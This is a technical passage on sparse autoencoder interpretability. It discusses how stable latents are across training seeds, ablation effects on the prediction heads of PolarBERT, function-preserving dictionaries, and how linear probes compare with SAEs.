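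Removing the unstable latents damaged next-word prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents' individual decoder directions differed between runs, but together they spanned much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs learned different axes for the same subspace, but don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

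A small example shows what this does to a test on a head. Take the representation $(3, 1)$ and a head that outputs the first number. Two dictionaries both reconstruct the representation perfectly, and both happen to give it the code $(3, 1)$:

| | Decoder directions | Latent 1 removed | Latent 2 removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary 1 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Dictionary 2 | (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) | −2.4 | −0.6 | −3 |

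Only the first dictionary has a latent that is inert for this head, but removing both latents has the same effect in either dictionary. Results for sets of latents that span a subspace should therefore replicate better across autoencoders than results for single latents.

An SAE can reconstruct well even if its latents aren't reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its latents had a close match in the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% of latents had a close match. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting the stability of latents alongside reconstruction loss.

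Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched latents have the same effect. Li removed a latent from one layer of an image model (DINOv2 or SigLIP), separately removed its match from another seed's SAE, and compared the resulting changes in the model's final output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

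A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder directions.

Two latents can point the same way but fire on different parts of an image. At the layer where the edit happens, the same error equals

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the latents' values across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the most favourable $r$, this can't be lower than $1 - c^2\rho^2$, so passing at that layer requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7, the usual threshold for a match, would fail even if they always fired together. A head may still respond to them identically if they differ only in directions it ignores.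 Li compared the whole output of the image model, so the pass rate for a particular head could be higher or lower.

### Four dictionaries for PolarBERT

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four SAEs on PolarBERT's summaries with different seeds. They matched latents by role instead of by direction, searching each SAE separately for a bright-clean latent and an auxiliary latent. This tests whether the claim about the concept replicates, even if no individual latent reappears across seeds.

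| Latents removed | Head | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean latent | Direction | +0.034° | +0.029° | −0.039° | −0.011° |
| Bright-clean latent | Uncertainty | +0.31 | +0.19 | +0.30 | +0.61 |
| Clean family | Uncertainty | +0.78 | +0.84 | +1.01 | +0.81 |
| Auxiliary latent | Uncertainty | −0.059 | −0.011 | none found | −0.015 |
| Auxiliary family | Uncertainty | −0.085 | −0.089 | −0.093 | −0.091 |

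The bright-clean latent was inert for direction and causal for uncertainty in all four dictionaries, but the size of its effect on uncertainty varied threefold. Removing it would raise a predicted error of 10° to about 12° with seed 2 and to about 19° with seed 4.

Part of the reason is that the four latents don't track the concept equally well. Seed 4's latent separates bright, clean events from dim, auxiliary-dominated ones with an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.874 for seed 2's, which also failed one of the matching checks. The dictionaries also divide the information differently. Removing a second clean latent nearly doubles the effect with seed 2, to 0.37, but adds nothing with seed 4.

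The family effects were steadier, as the small example would suggest. Removing the auxiliary family gave almost the same result every time, but the single auxiliary latent passed only with seed 1. The evidence that the uncertainty head uses auxiliary information therefore comes from the family effect.

With seed 3, removing the clean family or the clean core changed the direction result by about 10°, although both removals were null with the other three seeds. The clean family is meant to exclude the brightness-support latent, but with seed 3 two latents shared the support role, and one apparently stayed in the family. A researcher who had trained only the seed 3 SAE might have wrongly concluded that the direction head depends on clean-event information.

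Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues attributed the effect to the support latent after seeing the result, which is a reason to doubt the explanation, but independent evidence supports it. Removing the main support latent raised the direction error by 11.6° to 14.8° with every seed, while removing either of seed 3's clean latents alone changed it by no more than 0.05°. Taking the support latent out of seed 3's clean core also lowered the core's effect on the uncertainty head from 0.68 to 0.30, still well above the controls. The decisive check would be to remove the clean family without the support latent and run the direction head again.

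The split also revealed that the direction head is more sensitive to one of seed 3's two support latents and the uncertainty head to the other, a difference the other dictionaries couldn't show.

Four seeds are still a small sample. A verdict that holds in only 47% of SAEs would hold in all four about 5% of the time. The four SAEs also share the same trunk, heads and test events, so their agreement doesn't show whether the verdict would hold if someone retrained PolarBERT.

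### Dictionaries trained to preserve a head's output

An ordinary SAE learns to reconstruct the representation, whether or not any head responds to what it reconstructs, so it could miss a direction that varies little but strongly affects a head. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) proposed training the SAE to preserve the model's output instead. For language models, they minimise the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's output probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. They report that these SAEs preserve performance better while using fewer latents.

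Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues adapted this idea to PolarBERT's direction head, $g$. Averaged over events, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{func}} = d\big(g(\hat h),\, g(h)\big) + \alpha\,\|h - \hat h\|_2^2$$

where $d$ is the angle between the two predicted directions. If $\alpha$ is 0, the training is purely functional, and the reconstruction can differ from $h$ in any way that leaves the prediction unchanged. A positive $\alpha$ anchors the reconstruction to the original vector.

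| Training | Latents causal for direction | Best AUROC for bright-clean events |
|---|---|---|
| Purely functional, run A | 16 | 0.53 |
| Purely functional, run B | 11 | 0.53 |
| Anchored, run A | 6 | 0.87 |
| Anchored, run B | 6 | 0.88 |

None of the causal latents passed the tests for any named concept. The purely functional dictionaries had no bright-clean latent, which makes sense if the direction head doesn't need one. Both anchored dictionaries had one, but it wasn't among the six causal latents.

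These results count against the objection that the ordinary SAE used the wrong directions for this head. The anchored dictionaries contain latents that affect direction as well as a bright-clean latent that doesn't, so a lack of causal latents can't explain their null result.

It is unclear what the causal latents represent. The researchers tested each latent against a fixed list of concepts, including zenith and azimuth, the two angles that define a direction. The head outputs a direction, so the causal latents must jointly carry information about those angles, even though none matched zenith or azimuth in the test. A latent might respond to one patch of sky, for example, or to a combination of angle and event shape. Failing to match individual latents to listed concepts is therefore weak evidence that the head's computation has no physical meaning.

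A weakness of purely functional training is that it doesn't keep $\hat h$ close to $h$, so the SAE could preserve the prediction with vectors unlike any the head normally receives.

All four of these dictionaries were also trained for the direction head alone, which makes them a poor basis for comparing heads, like the game-playing agent's SAE described earlier. A fairer loss would include every head:

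$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_g \frac{d_g\big(g(\hat h),\, g(h)\big)}{s_g} + \alpha\,\|h - \hat h\|_2^2$$

Here $s_g$ is the average effect of mean replacement on head $g$, which puts the heads on a common scale.

### Layer depth and SAE family

Published SAEs differ in much more than their seeds. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several families of SAEs. They used latents tied to a single word because removing such a latent has a clear expected effect, which is to lower the model's score for that word. In 178 of 208 combinations of SAE type and layer, removing these latents lowered the score more than removing control latents of similar strength did.

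The effect of removing a latent depended strongly on its depth. In Gemma-2-2B, using Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, removing a latent lowered the word's logit by 0.02 on average in the first quarter of the layers and by 0.26 in the last quarter. But removing an early latent disrupted the layers between it and the output about seven times as much as removing a late one. An early latent can therefore have almost no direct effect on the output but a large effect on the rest of the trunk.

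Cho and colleagues also conclude that the SAE family matters. After each removal, they checked whether the word kept roughly its original rank when they applied the model's output layer directly to the edited representation. It did for 96% to 98% of latents from the Llama Scope family, compared with 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope on Gemma 2. But they tested Llama Scope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the other families only on Gemma models and GPT-2, so the difference could come from the language models.

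Comparisons within one model are more informative. In Gemma-3-1B, removing single-word latents had a significant effect in 18 of 25 layers with BatchTopK SAEs, but in only 9 of 26 with Gemma Scope SAEs. In Gemma-2-2B, the effect was significant in 24 of 25 layers with BatchTopK and in all 26 with Gemma Scope. The choice of SAE can therefore change the verdict for the same kind of latent and the same output, but it doesn't always.

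The cause is uncertain. Cho and colleagues suspect the training recipe, because changing only the function that decides which latents are active produced a difference in the opposite direction. That comparison covered one layer and was only modestly significant ($p = 0.036$).

Interpretability is a weak guide for choosing an SAE. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports a rank correlation of only 0.30 between interpretability and steering success across 90 SAEs for three language models. The correlation fell to about zero when the researchers selected latents by how much each one changed the next-word probabilities.

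### Testing heads without an SAE

A head can be tested without any dictionary. Choose a unit direction $v$, replace the representation's component along it with the average, and run the head:

$$h' = h - \big(v\cdot(h - \bar h)\big)\,v$$

The direction can come from a linear probe, or it can be a principal component, which is one of the perpendicular directions along which the representations vary most. Principal components don't depend on a random seed, but components with similar variances can mix when the data change. Liao and Cao's pendulum experiment used a probe's direction instead of an SAE, and the effect of editing that direction depended on the head.

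For PolarBERT, the tenth principal component identifies clean events with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.91 for the bright-clean latent. It identifies auxiliary-dominated events as well as the auxiliary latent does. The component puts both properties on one axis, while the SAE gives them separate latents. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compared how well these directions identify the properties, but didn't test how removing the component or the probe directions affects the heads' outputs. That test would be an easy way to check their main result.

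The best probe direction for reading a property may be a bad direction to edit along. Suppose the representation is $(x + n, n)$, where $x$ is the property and $n$ is unrelated noise, both averaging 0. A probe with direction $(1, -1)$ recovers $x$ exactly by subtracting the second number from the first. Removing the component along that direction gives $(n + x/2,\; n + x/2)$. The output of a head that uses only the second number would then change by $x/2$, even though that number originally contained no information about $x$. The right edit is along $(1, 0)$, the direction the representation moves when $x$ changes. An SAE can avoid this mistake because it reads with an encoder direction and edits along a separate decoder direction.

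The case for using an SAE is weaker if the property is already known and labelled. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues as evidence that SAE latents can do worse than linear probes on labelled concepts, and they found examples themselves. A probe separates events with high and low direction error with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the tests for error. A probe using the original 256 numbers also predicts how concentrated an event's charge is better than one using all 1,024 latents ($R^2 = 0.60$ versus 0.51), so the SAE makes some information harder to recover even though its reconstruction is accurate. In Tiwari and colleagues' truth experiment, removing the probe's single direction changed about as many answers as removing the best set of 16 latents.

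The usual reply is that a probe requires someone to name and label the concept first, while an SAE can be used to find concepts nobody thought to look for. A 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), recommends in its title using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known ones.

PolarBERT provides only limited support for this reply. The researchers found the bright-clean and auxiliary latents by ranking the dictionary against labels they had already defined, so they could have trained probes for the same concepts. When they searched more freely for latents that vary with an event's direction, they found many candidates, but none passed the matched tests. The best example of discovery is the support latent, which has a large effect on both heads. It doesn't track any listed property well enough for a probe to have been an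 obvious way to find it, and the researchers still don't know what it represents.
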